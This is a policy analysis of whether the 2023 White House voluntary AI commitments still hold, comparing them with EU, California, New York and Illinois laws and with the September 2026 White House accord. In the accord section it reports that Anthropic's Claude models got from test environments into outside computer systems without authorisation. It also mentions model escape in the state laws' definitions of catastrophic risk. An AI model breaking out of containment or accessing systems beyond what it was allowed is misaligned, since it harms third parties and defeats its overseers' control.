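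Anthropic kept using the page as its public account of itself. In November 2025 it answered a question about its whistleblowing policy from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, by referring to the page. In the version updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic still introduces the page as an account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments and still includes a section for listing them. Whether that list still includes the 2023 commitments has not been established, and the last confirmed date on which it did is August 2025. The tags now include newer pledges, such as one called the Trusted Tech Alliance, but still do not include the 2023 commitments.

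### Why a company goes on doing what it promised

By July 2026 Anthropic was giving reasons other than the 2023 commitments for much of the conduct they cover. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, explains how it assesses its models for cyber, biological and other threats and how it protects their weights. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would do both. Anthropic now describes the framework as how it complies with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and with other regulatory requirements. It has kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will add as models become more dangerous, but describes it as a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be.

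The same thing has happened with watermarks. In August 2025 Anthropic said that watermarking mostly applied to images, which Claude did not produce, and that it was keeping up with developments in the field. In July 2026 it wrote that it was preparing to comply with the applicable laws by their deadlines.

Anthropic may still feel bound by what it promised in 2023. A company can have several reasons for testing a model, and it will naturally mention the law when describing a document it wrote to comply with that law. But once a statute, a company policy and an old promise all call for the same conduct, that conduct is no longer evidence that the promise is having any effect.

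Before the change of administration, FedScoop noted in 2024 that it was not clear whether companies had made their efforts only because of the pledge, and the January emails give grounds for that doubt. Under the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws, Palantir told the Brennan Center about a bounty program it had started in 2019, four years before it made its commitments to the White House. Google began its answers by saying that the commitments built on work it had started in 2014. OpenAI said that several of the efforts it listed went beyond the scope of the commitments. The commitments cannot explain why companies started work that predates them, although they might help explain why companies continue it.

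The Frontier Model Forum and its research fund are better candidates for something the promises brought about. The companies had promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced this one the same month. That October, the forum's founders and several philanthropic partners created a $10 million fund for AI safety research. According to OpenAI's email to the Brennan Center, the first round of grants paid out over $3 million to 12 recipients in four countries. The forum has also outlasted the administration that asked for it. Anthropic reports that in 2026 the forum announced plans to extend its information sharing beyond its members.

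Progress reports may be another effect of the commitments. Google published an account of its work on them in 2023. Salesforce followed in the autumn of 2024 with a report that, according to FedScoop, described better red-teaming and less toxic output from one of its features. A company would probably not publish its progress on commitments it had not made. But even the forum is an uncertain example, because the four companies may already have been planning it when they agreed to promise one.

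The evidence would be more convincing if a company had kept one of the promises to its own disadvantage, when no law or customer required it to, and had given the promise as its reason. The companies described no such case to FedScoop or the Brennan Center. Clark came closest when he wrote that Anthropic follows the commitments, not merely that it tests its models, but he was explaining an edit to a web page.

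### Scores from Biden's last year

The most thorough measurement of what the companies did is still the study by Wang and colleagues, which found an average score of 53%. The team counted only what companies had published about themselves, not leaks or press reports. Two members separately scored each company on 30 indicators. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. It was unclear, for example, what a company had to do to have "advanced privacy". The team usually awarded the point for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contrary elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

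Of the individual commitments, companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average score of 92%. That average includes the half of the companies that had nothing to mark because their models generate neither. The other eight averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

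Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, and eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for securing weights, which fits the individual company scores it reports, although one passage gives 22.9%. The zeros for rewards are more damaging because a need for secrecy cannot explain them. A company that offers a reward will normally advertise it to attract reports, so if Wang and colleagues could not find one, it probably did not exist.

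Among these five companies, responses to questions about the commitments were a poor guide to scores. Inflection and Scale AI, which told FedScoop that they stood by the commitments, each scored 37%, and Nvidia scored 50%. Anthropic and Microsoft, which declined to comment, scored 80% and 73%. Five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the scoring favours companies that publish a great deal.

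Wang and colleagues also found a large gap between the companies that joined in July 2023, which averaged 69%, and those that joined that September, which averaged 45%. The researchers suggest that the commitments were a better fit for the July companies' business practices. Those companies also had slightly longer to publish something, but both groups had more than 15 months. If fit explains the gap, the scores partly measure how closely the White House's list resembled what the largest developers were already doing.

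All this evidence stops on 31 December 2024, 20 days before Trump took office. Although Wang and colleagues published the paper in a conference's proceedings in October 2025, nine months into his term, it covers how companies behaved under Biden, not how they behave when the government has stopped reminding them of the commitments. Its only comment on what happened afterwards is that the commitments "were not undone" when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order.

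Other groups have since assessed the companies on different subjects. The Future of Life Institute asks about whistleblowing, among other things, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes topics such as where the company gets its training data. The White House list contains no promise about either, so a company's results in both assessments could change without any change in how well it keeps its 2023 commitments.

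Someone could repeat the 2024 exercise, because Wang and colleagues released their search scripts, their sources and a justification for every score, but the results would need careful interpretation. In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, based on their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed agreements with CAISI, so they would probably get the point today. Their scores would then rise under Trump because of agreements that his officials negotiated for their own purposes. Companies would also keep their points for anything that a state law now requires them to publish.

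To find out whether the 2023 commitments still make a difference, a researcher would have to score developers that never made them, such as xAI, and see whether the companies that did score higher. For future commitments, Wang and colleagues recommend a simpler step. Companies would publish a report, perhaps six months after making the commitments, on what they did about each one. Wang and colleagues particularly want these reports to distinguish what a company changed because of its commitments from what it would have done anyway.

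## Has any regulation ended the 2023 commitments by their own terms?

No regulation in force by early December 2026 has clearly ended the 2023 commitments, although two laws now cover some of the same issues. Under the duration clause, companies "intend" their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to large AI developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable. A company could still argue that the European and Californian laws have ended some of its promises, but the strength of that argument depends on how one reads the clause.

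### Reading the clause

In the White House's wording, companies "commit" to publish reports on their models but only "intend" the commitments to last until regulation arrives. If "intend" only describes what the companies had in mind in July 2023, a company could change its mind without contradicting the clause. But a company that gave up its commitments before any regulation arrived would be breaking its word if the clause is a term of the promise.

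Lawyers who wrote about the text in 2023 generally treated the sentence on duration as a term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* told the law firm's clients that the commitments "will remain in effect" until regulation, and warned that a company that failed to keep them might face action from the FTC for deceptive business practices. EDRM's *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI from OpenAI* (2023), a commentary for legal professionals, described the duration as something the parties had agreed on. This seems the better reading, since a promise the company could drop at will would be worth very little.

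The word "regulations" is harder to interpret. In American law it usually means rules made by an agency, not statutes passed by a legislature, and the sentence before the duration clause refers to "existing laws and regulations" as if the two were different. On a literal reading, a statute such as SB 53 might not count. But Biden's officials wrote in the same document that AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", and it would be strange if a Commerce Department rule could end the promises but an act of Congress could not. EDRM's paraphrase, "enforceable laws and regulations", is probably what everyone meant.

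The clause does not specify whose regulations count. In 2023 most observers seem to have assumed that they would be federal. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* presented the commitments as an immediate step before a longer push for laws from Congress, and the White House promised in the text itself to "pursue bipartisan legislation". Morrison & Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* called it an open question when federal regulators would meet the clause's condition, although it also mentioned the EU's draft AI Act and China's new rules on generative AI. But the word "federal" is not in the clause, and the drafters were specific elsewhere. In the promise on information sharing, for example, companies agree to engage with governments, "including the U.S. government".

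However, if every country's rules counted, the commitments would have begun to expire before eight of the companies joined them in September 2023, which would be absurd. China's rules, which cover discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content, took effect on 15 August, less than four weeks after the first seven companies made their promises. If foreign laws are to count, there must be some limit, and the obvious one is that a law can end a company's promise only if it binds that company. The AI Act and SB 53 could pass that test, at least for companies whose models are large enough.

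"Substantially the same issues" could refer to the whole list or to one commitment at a time. The wording favours the whole list, because "these voluntary commitments" remain in effect together until regulations cover the issues they deal with. But a regulation probably doesn't have to match all eight. No legislature is likely to order Microsoft to work on the early detection of cancer, so the commitments would probably never expire if the clause required a full match. "Substantially" must allow for some gaps, but the text contains no guidance on how many.

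"Issues" is also a loose word, since a law could address the same issue as a promise but require much less of the company. New York's legislators faced a similar problem when they let compliance with federal incident-reporting rules replace compliance with their own. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows this only where the federal standard is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A state office makes the comparison and must withdraw its approval if the federal standard stops qualifying. The 2023 clause sets a looser test and doesn't assign anyone to apply it.

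Although "come into force" is the clearest of the four phrases, Morrison & Foerster and EDRM both paraphrased it carelessly, writing that the commitments would last until regulations were "enacted". New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, so it would already count under their wording, but under the actual clause it cannot count until it takes effect in January 2027.

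None of these phrases depends on who is president, but a president can affect the outcome by signing or vetoing a bill. Trump's opposition to burdensome regulation has probably made the commitments last longer than Biden's officials expected. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024 and signed a broad AI law in 2025, the commitments might well have ended by now. There is no such law under Trump, so the clause gives companies no reason to stop following them.

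### What the laws cover

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two tiers of duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how a company can meet them.

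SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million.

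New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed changes with the legislature before signing an earlier version in December 2025, and she signed the resulting amendments in March 2026. These aligned the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026).

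The table compares what these laws cover with the eight commitments. "Partly" means that a law covers some of what the companies promised.

| 2023 commitment | EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since 2 August 2025) | California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Mostly: evaluation and risk assessment | Partly: catastrophic risks only | Partly: catastrophic risks only | None |
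| Information sharing | Partly: serious incidents | Partly: critical safety incidents | Partly: critical safety incidents | None |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Rewards for finding flaws | No | No | No | None |
| Marking AI-generated sound and pictures | Not in these duties | No | No | None |
| Public reports on new models | Partly: documentation, mostly unpublished | Partly: uses, restrictions and catastrophic risks | Partly: uses, restrictions and catastrophic risks | None |
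| Research on harm to society | No | No | No | None |
| AI for large problems, and education | No | No | No | None |

The 2023 commitments and the state laws match most closely on model weights. In 2023 the companies promised "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The 2023 promise is more specific in one respect, because it limits access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, while the state laws require a company to describe its own practices. But New York can fine a large developer that does not follow its own framework, while nobody could fine a company for breaking the 2023 promise.

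The state laws are narrower than the 2023 commitments on red-teaming. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model has to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The White House listed much the same dangers in 2023, but also included bias and discrimination. A model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants would not meet the states' definition. The companies also promised to use outside experts, while California and New York require only that large developers describe how they use third parties. The EU's code of practice comes closer to the commitments because it also covers risks to fundamental rights and large-scale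 manipulation.

The reporting requirements differ in a similar way. Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer must publish a new model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use, and a large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It can put all of this in the model card or system card that it would probably publish anyway. The 2023 promise also covers important limits on a model's performance, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company could therefore comply with the act and still omit much of what it promised the public in 2023.

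Information sharing is the weakest of the partial matches. The laws require companies to report serious incidents to authorities within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that discovers a way around a model's safeguards may have nothing to report if no one has been hurt. In 2023 companies promised to share such discoveries with each other and with governments. The Frontier Model Forum still does this work, though none of these laws require it.

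The rules on marking AI-generated content are outside the laws in the table. A separate part of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. California's AI Transparency Act, which is separate from SB 53, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to build in disclosures and offer a detection tool. As of the end of 2025, both sets of rules were due to take effect in August 2026. If those rules count as regulations, the promise on marking is among the best covered of the eight.

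None of the laws considered here requires a company to keep the remaining commitments, which are to reward outsiders who find flaws, research harm to society, help with large problems and support education. California's whistleblower protections help somewhat to expose flaws, but they are for employees. New York will also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but it will not pay them, and a flaw is not usually an incident until something has gone badly wrong.

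### Narrow and broad readings

On the narrow reading, only a single federal regime covering substantially the whole list can end the commitments. No such regime exists, so all eight remain in effect. Executive Order 14110 never covered most of the list and is no longer in force. Order 14409 and the September 2026 White House accord don't qualify because both rely on voluntary cooperation.

On the broad reading, each commitment ends as soon as any law that binds the company covers its subject. The promise to guard model weights would have ended on 2 August 2025 for a company that sells a sufficiently powerful model in Europe, or five months later if only American laws count. The promise on marking would probably have ended too. Whether the promises on red-teaming and public reports would have ended depends on whether "substantially" allows for the missing material on bias. The promise on information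 sharing probably survives, since no law deals with sharing between companies. The promises on rewards, research and large problems survive on any reading that takes the commitments one by one.

This dispute does not affect whether Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its promise. Google released the model in March 2025, more than four months before the EU's duties applied and nine months before SB 53 took effect, so the promise to publish a report was still in effect on either reading. For a similar delay in 2026, Google could argue that the promise had ended, but if the model was large enough for SB 53, Google would still be subject to a law that, unlike the promise, carries a penalty.

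The broad reading avoids holding a company to an old, vague promise when a legislature has written a better rule on the same subject, and it fits the White House's description of the commitments as a bridge to law. But it works badly for companies that the laws don't reach. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power developers use, counted only three models above California's threshold. Two came from xAI, which never made the 2023 commitments, and one from OpenAI. Such estimates can be wrong, and Anthropic has written a compliance framework for SB 53 although none of its models was on Epoch's list. Still, several of the 16 companies have probably never trained a model that large. If SB 53 ended the promise on weights for everyone, it would have released Stability AI, which the law does not cover.

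This can be resolved by deciding whether each promise has ended for each company, so that SB 53 ends OpenAI's promise but not Stability AI's. The clause does not rule this out, but it is very different from what people in 2023 thought they were being told. A reader would need to know each model's training compute and each company's revenue to work out which of 128 promises were still in effect.

The state legislatures did not present their laws as a replacement for companies' own efforts either. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, in which legislators say that they want more transparency and that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's legislators used nearly the same words. They also found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that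 a law was needed because the information was inconsistent and not every developer supplied enough. This is good evidence that voluntary promises led to legislation, as Biden's officials had hoped, but weaker evidence that legislators meant the laws to end those promises.

A company might do better with a position between the two readings. In the summer of 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers release the same models across the country. If so, the United States has national regulation in practice, and it should not matter that Congress didn't write it. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the same laws as part of "an emerging patchwork".

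Even if Davis Wright Tremaine is right, only California's law is in force so far. Illinois requires disclosure statements from January 2027, but its safety frameworks and its main innovation, annual audits by independent outsiders, do not begin until January 2028. More importantly, the three laws cover nearly the same subjects. The New York and Illinois laws extend the rules to more places, but they add no requirements for research on discrimination or rewards for people who find flaws. Unless "substantially" means something like "about half", the state laws will not end the full list of commitments in 2027 or 2028 either.

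### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, could affect the commitments in two opposite ways. Congress could override the state laws that a company relies on when it says its promises have ended, or it could pass the federal regime that the narrow reading requires.

The federal government has not so far overridden the state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws and dropped it. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. According to CSIS, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with onerous ones. A president cannot repeal a state's statute by executive order, and the order did not stop New York Governor Kathy Hochul from signing the final RAISE Act three months later or Illinois from passing its own law. *Regulating the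 Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, still counts all three states' laws as enacted.

Several bills would have gone further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Some safety advocates thought this was a bad trade-off. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one group believed the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

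Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Later the same week, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved by House committees over the summer had reached the House floor. By early December Congress had not passed a federal framework, so pre-emption had not changed the answer on either reading.

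If a bill like the FRONTIER Act passed, it would be the first serious candidate for ending the commitments under the narrow reading, because it would be federal and would cover much of what the companies promised about testing and reports. But the summary from Obernolte and his colleagues does not mention marking AI-generated pictures or studying discrimination, so people would still have to argue about whether the law covered "substantially" the same issues.

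A federal law that only blocked state laws could leave OpenAI with neither a Californian duty nor a promise to guard its weights. Suppose that SB 53 ended the promise on 1 January 2026, and Congress then suspended SB 53 for three years without replacing it. The promise would not return, because the clause makes promises last "until" regulation comes into force and does not revive them if the regulation later disappears. This is a good reason to prefer a reading on which a durable regime has to cover most of the list before any of the promises end. The companies offered the commitments to fill a gap in the law, and letting a short-lived statute end them permanently would defeat that purpose.

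### The promises on sexual images

In September 2024, Biden's White House obtained another set of promises, on image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing intimate pictures of people without their consent and using AI to fabricate them. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly, test their models repeatedly to prevent such output, and remove nude images from training data where appropriate. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that supplies web data, promised only to source data responsibly. In this case a federal law did follow, and Trump signed it.

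The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It also required online platforms to set up a process by May 2026 to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The FTC enforces the removal requirement.

The Act and the 2024 promises address the same abuse at different stages. The promises cover what goes into a model and what comes out, while the Act covers people who publish the pictures and platforms that host them. An AI company that trained an image generator on a large collection of nude photographs and never tested it for abuse would break all of its 2024 promises, but it could still comply with the Act as long as it did not publish or host the results.

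The White House does not appear to have attached a duration clause to the 2024 promises, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act could not end them the way regulation can end the 2023 commitments. The 2024 promises are still useful for testing what "issues" means in the 2023 wording. The Act covers substantially the same issue as the 2024 promises if the word means harms, but the two barely overlap if it means what companies have to do. The second reading is better, because under the first, a law against publishing fake nudes would free developers from promises about training data that no law had replaced.

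At least one company has acted as if its promises survived the Act. In July 2026, two months after the Act's deadline for platforms, Anthropic still cited the White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse as a reason for its work on the subject. This required little of the company, since Claude does not generate images or video of people.

### Canada's bridge to a bill that died

In September 2023, Canada's government launched a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, with commitments in areas including safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. The code describes these as measures for firms to apply before binding regulation under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and its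 unfinished government bills.

The code has no expiry date and no provision for the bill's failure. Its purpose was to have companies behave responsibly while Canada had no binding rules, and Canada still had none after the bill died, so the code became more useful, if anything. This weakens any argument by a signatory that the code was a bridge to one specific law and lapsed when the bill failed.

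The Canadian government took that view at first. In March 2025, two months after the bill died, it announced more signatories and published a guide to help managers of AI systems put the code into practice. The minister responsible was still François-Philippe Champagne, who had launched the code. These steps are evidence that the government stood by its own program, but they don't establish how firmly Mark Carney's government, which took office later that month under the same party, has supported the code since.

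The White House clause is more durable than the Canadian wording because it does not name a bill. Even if Congress rejects the FRONTIER Act and every other pending proposal, none of the 16 companies would have grounds to say that the law they were waiting for will never come.

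## Did the September 2026 White House accord replace the 2023 commitments?

The accord that Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 did not replace the 2023 commitments for most companies, and probably not for any. It is voluntary, so it is not the kind of regulation that would end the commitments under their duration clause. A newer promise can also supersede an older one, but this one covers little of the 2023 list, and 11 of the 16 companies did not sign it. No detailed press account of the accord's text mentions a reference to the earlier commitments.

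### One document with two names

The document's own title appears to be "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That title is used in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), an article by the Indian news agency ANI that has the fullest account of the text, and in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, which includes pictures of the document. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social, as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They point out that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump prefers the term, and he ordered federal agencies to use it on the same day.

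Reports also disagree about the accord's length. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it a one-page pact, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) puts it at two pages, including the signature page.

The 2023 White House list had no signature block, but the September 2026 accord carries the signatures of Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Trump also signed it. As far as press accounts show, the text gives the government no duties, so it is hard to say what Trump's signature commits him or his office to.

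### The four layers

The companies signed five weeks before the midterm elections, after a run of incidents in which their models had broken into other people's computer systems. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into outside systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

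In response, the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on those reports.

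The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The companies commit to the steps "regardless of whether this is required", whereas under the 2023 duration clause they intended their promises to last until regulation arrived. A future statute on audits would therefore not end the accord, though it might make it redundant.

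ANI's account, which seems to cover the document from start to finish, mentions no clause on earlier commitments, duration, withdrawal or interpretation. The other detailed accounts don't mention one either, and reporters are unlikely to have all missed a clause in a one-page document. These accounts also give no deadline for the companies to put the four layers in place and no definition of a frontier model. The missing definition matters most for Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. The 2023 texts did include a test, though an ambiguous one, for which models they covered.

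### What it repeats, adds and leaves out

| 2023 commitment | 2026 White House accord |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Partly: monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, with outside assessment of the controls |
| Information sharing | Partly: regular meetings between the companies about standards |
| Security of model weights | Not mentioned |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Not mentioned |
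| Marking AI-generated sound and pictures | Not mentioned |
| Public reports on new models | Not mentioned |
| Research on harm to society | Not mentioned |
| AI for large problems, and education | Not mentioned |

Even the two partial matches are loose. In 2023 the companies promised to use outside experts for red-teaming, whereas the outsiders in the accord assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that a company runs every planned test and follows up every result without ever trying to get a recipe for a nerve agent out of the model. Similarly, companies that meet to discuss best practices may not tell each other about new ways around their safeguards, and no account mentions a promise to tell the government.

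The accord is stronger than the 2023 list in some respects. It requires companies to fix the problems they find, which the 2023 promise on red-teaming did not, but it lets them decide what counts as fixed and still does not make release depend on it. It also gives particular people inside each company the job of checking. The 2023 list did not do this, but the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had made, already included assigned responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, likewise note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had committed to them.

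The accord's attention to training and testing is newer. In 2023 the White House described the commitments as meant to make products safe before release, according to the Associated Press article *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Testing was meant to help companies find dangers in time. By 2026 the tests themselves had become dangerous, since Claude had reached outside systems from Anthropic's test environments. A company could have fully kept its 2023 promise on red-teaming and still had such an accident.

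The September 2026 accord has no equivalent of the 2023 promise to keep thieves from breaking into the companies' systems and stealing model weights. Its promise to stop models from hacking addresses a different risk, that models will break into other people's systems.

Public reporting is the most serious omission. The accord's many reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. According to the text, the four layers will give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", yet no promise to publish anything appears in any account of it. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March 2025, Fortune covered the release as a broken promise to the White House. It would not have broken any such promise if the accord had been the only one in force.

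The omission of watermarks and bias is easier to explain. Europe and California already had rules on marking AI-generated content, and the Trump administration was unlikely to ask for research on discrimination. This might be why the White House did not repeat the promises in 2026, but it does not show that the companies withdrew them.

### Five of the sixteen

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both Biden's 2023 commitments and the accord. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed only the 2023 commitments, and xAI signed only the accord.

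The accord could replace only the 2023 promises of the companies that signed it. Even if it replaced all of those, 88 of the original 128 promises would remain, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, two major companies that were in the first group at the White House in July 2023. If the 2023 commitments have ended for these two companies, the accord is not the reason.

It would also be strange if the accord had replaced the 2023 commitments for the five companies that signed it. OpenAI and Google, which build some of the most capable models in the world, would no longer have to publish a report on each significant new model, and Google would no longer have to mark its AI-generated images. Cohere would still have to publish the reports, and Stability AI would still have to mark its images. Anyone who wanted to release companies from outdated commitments would be unlikely to start with the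 largest developers.

A simpler reason to doubt that the accord superseded the 2023 commitments is that a company can keep both. Suppose the paper mill, having promised the old mayor to test the river every month, promises the new mayor to hire an outside inspector and report to its own board. The mill can do both and never said the second promise replaced the first, so nobody would conclude that the monthly tests could stop. Anthropic can likewise publish system cards, guard its weights and have an auditor. People who draft a contract to replace an earlier one normally say so in the contract, and the accord apparently does not.

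The best argument that the accord replaced the 2023 commitments relies on the circumstances of the signing more than the text, but the signing seems too unclear to count as a release. The White House got eight promises when it asked in 2023 and four when it asked again in 2026 under Trump, who signed the new list. An executive might reasonably take the shorter list as what the government now expects and regard the rest as left over from an earlier administration. If the 2023 promises were owed to the government, Trump's signature might even look like a tacit release from whatever the new list omits. But in the remarks that reporters quoted from the White House that day, neither Trump nor any of the executives mentioned the 2023 commitments, and it is difficult to release someone from a promise without referring to it.

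### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He also said that the companies would police each other and that "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles" that "sets forth expectations". His description is weaker than the document, in which the companies say they "are committed to doing this". At Bletchley, Sunak had made the opposite mistake, describing a firmer agreement than the published statement contained.

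Trump called the accord "morally binding," but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and that safety advocates distinguished a morally binding agreement from an enforceable one. The 2023 commitments had no penalties either. Trump's phrase still helps the case that those older promises survive. If a promise can bind a company even though no court will enforce it, the lack of a penalty doesn't show that the 2023 commitments never bound anyone. Trump's officials could not easily hold OpenAI to the 2026 accord on moral grounds while dismissing its 2023 commitments as unenforceable.

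Supporters of the accord mostly liked that it left the work to the companies. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

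In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This seems right, since each company designs its own controls and the press accounts mention no rule about who may audit them or what makes an auditor independent. A company with modest controls that work as intended could get a better audit result than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail.

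Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents, Rugaber and colleagues report. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm. Some industry leaders were not far from this view. Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", and both he and Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

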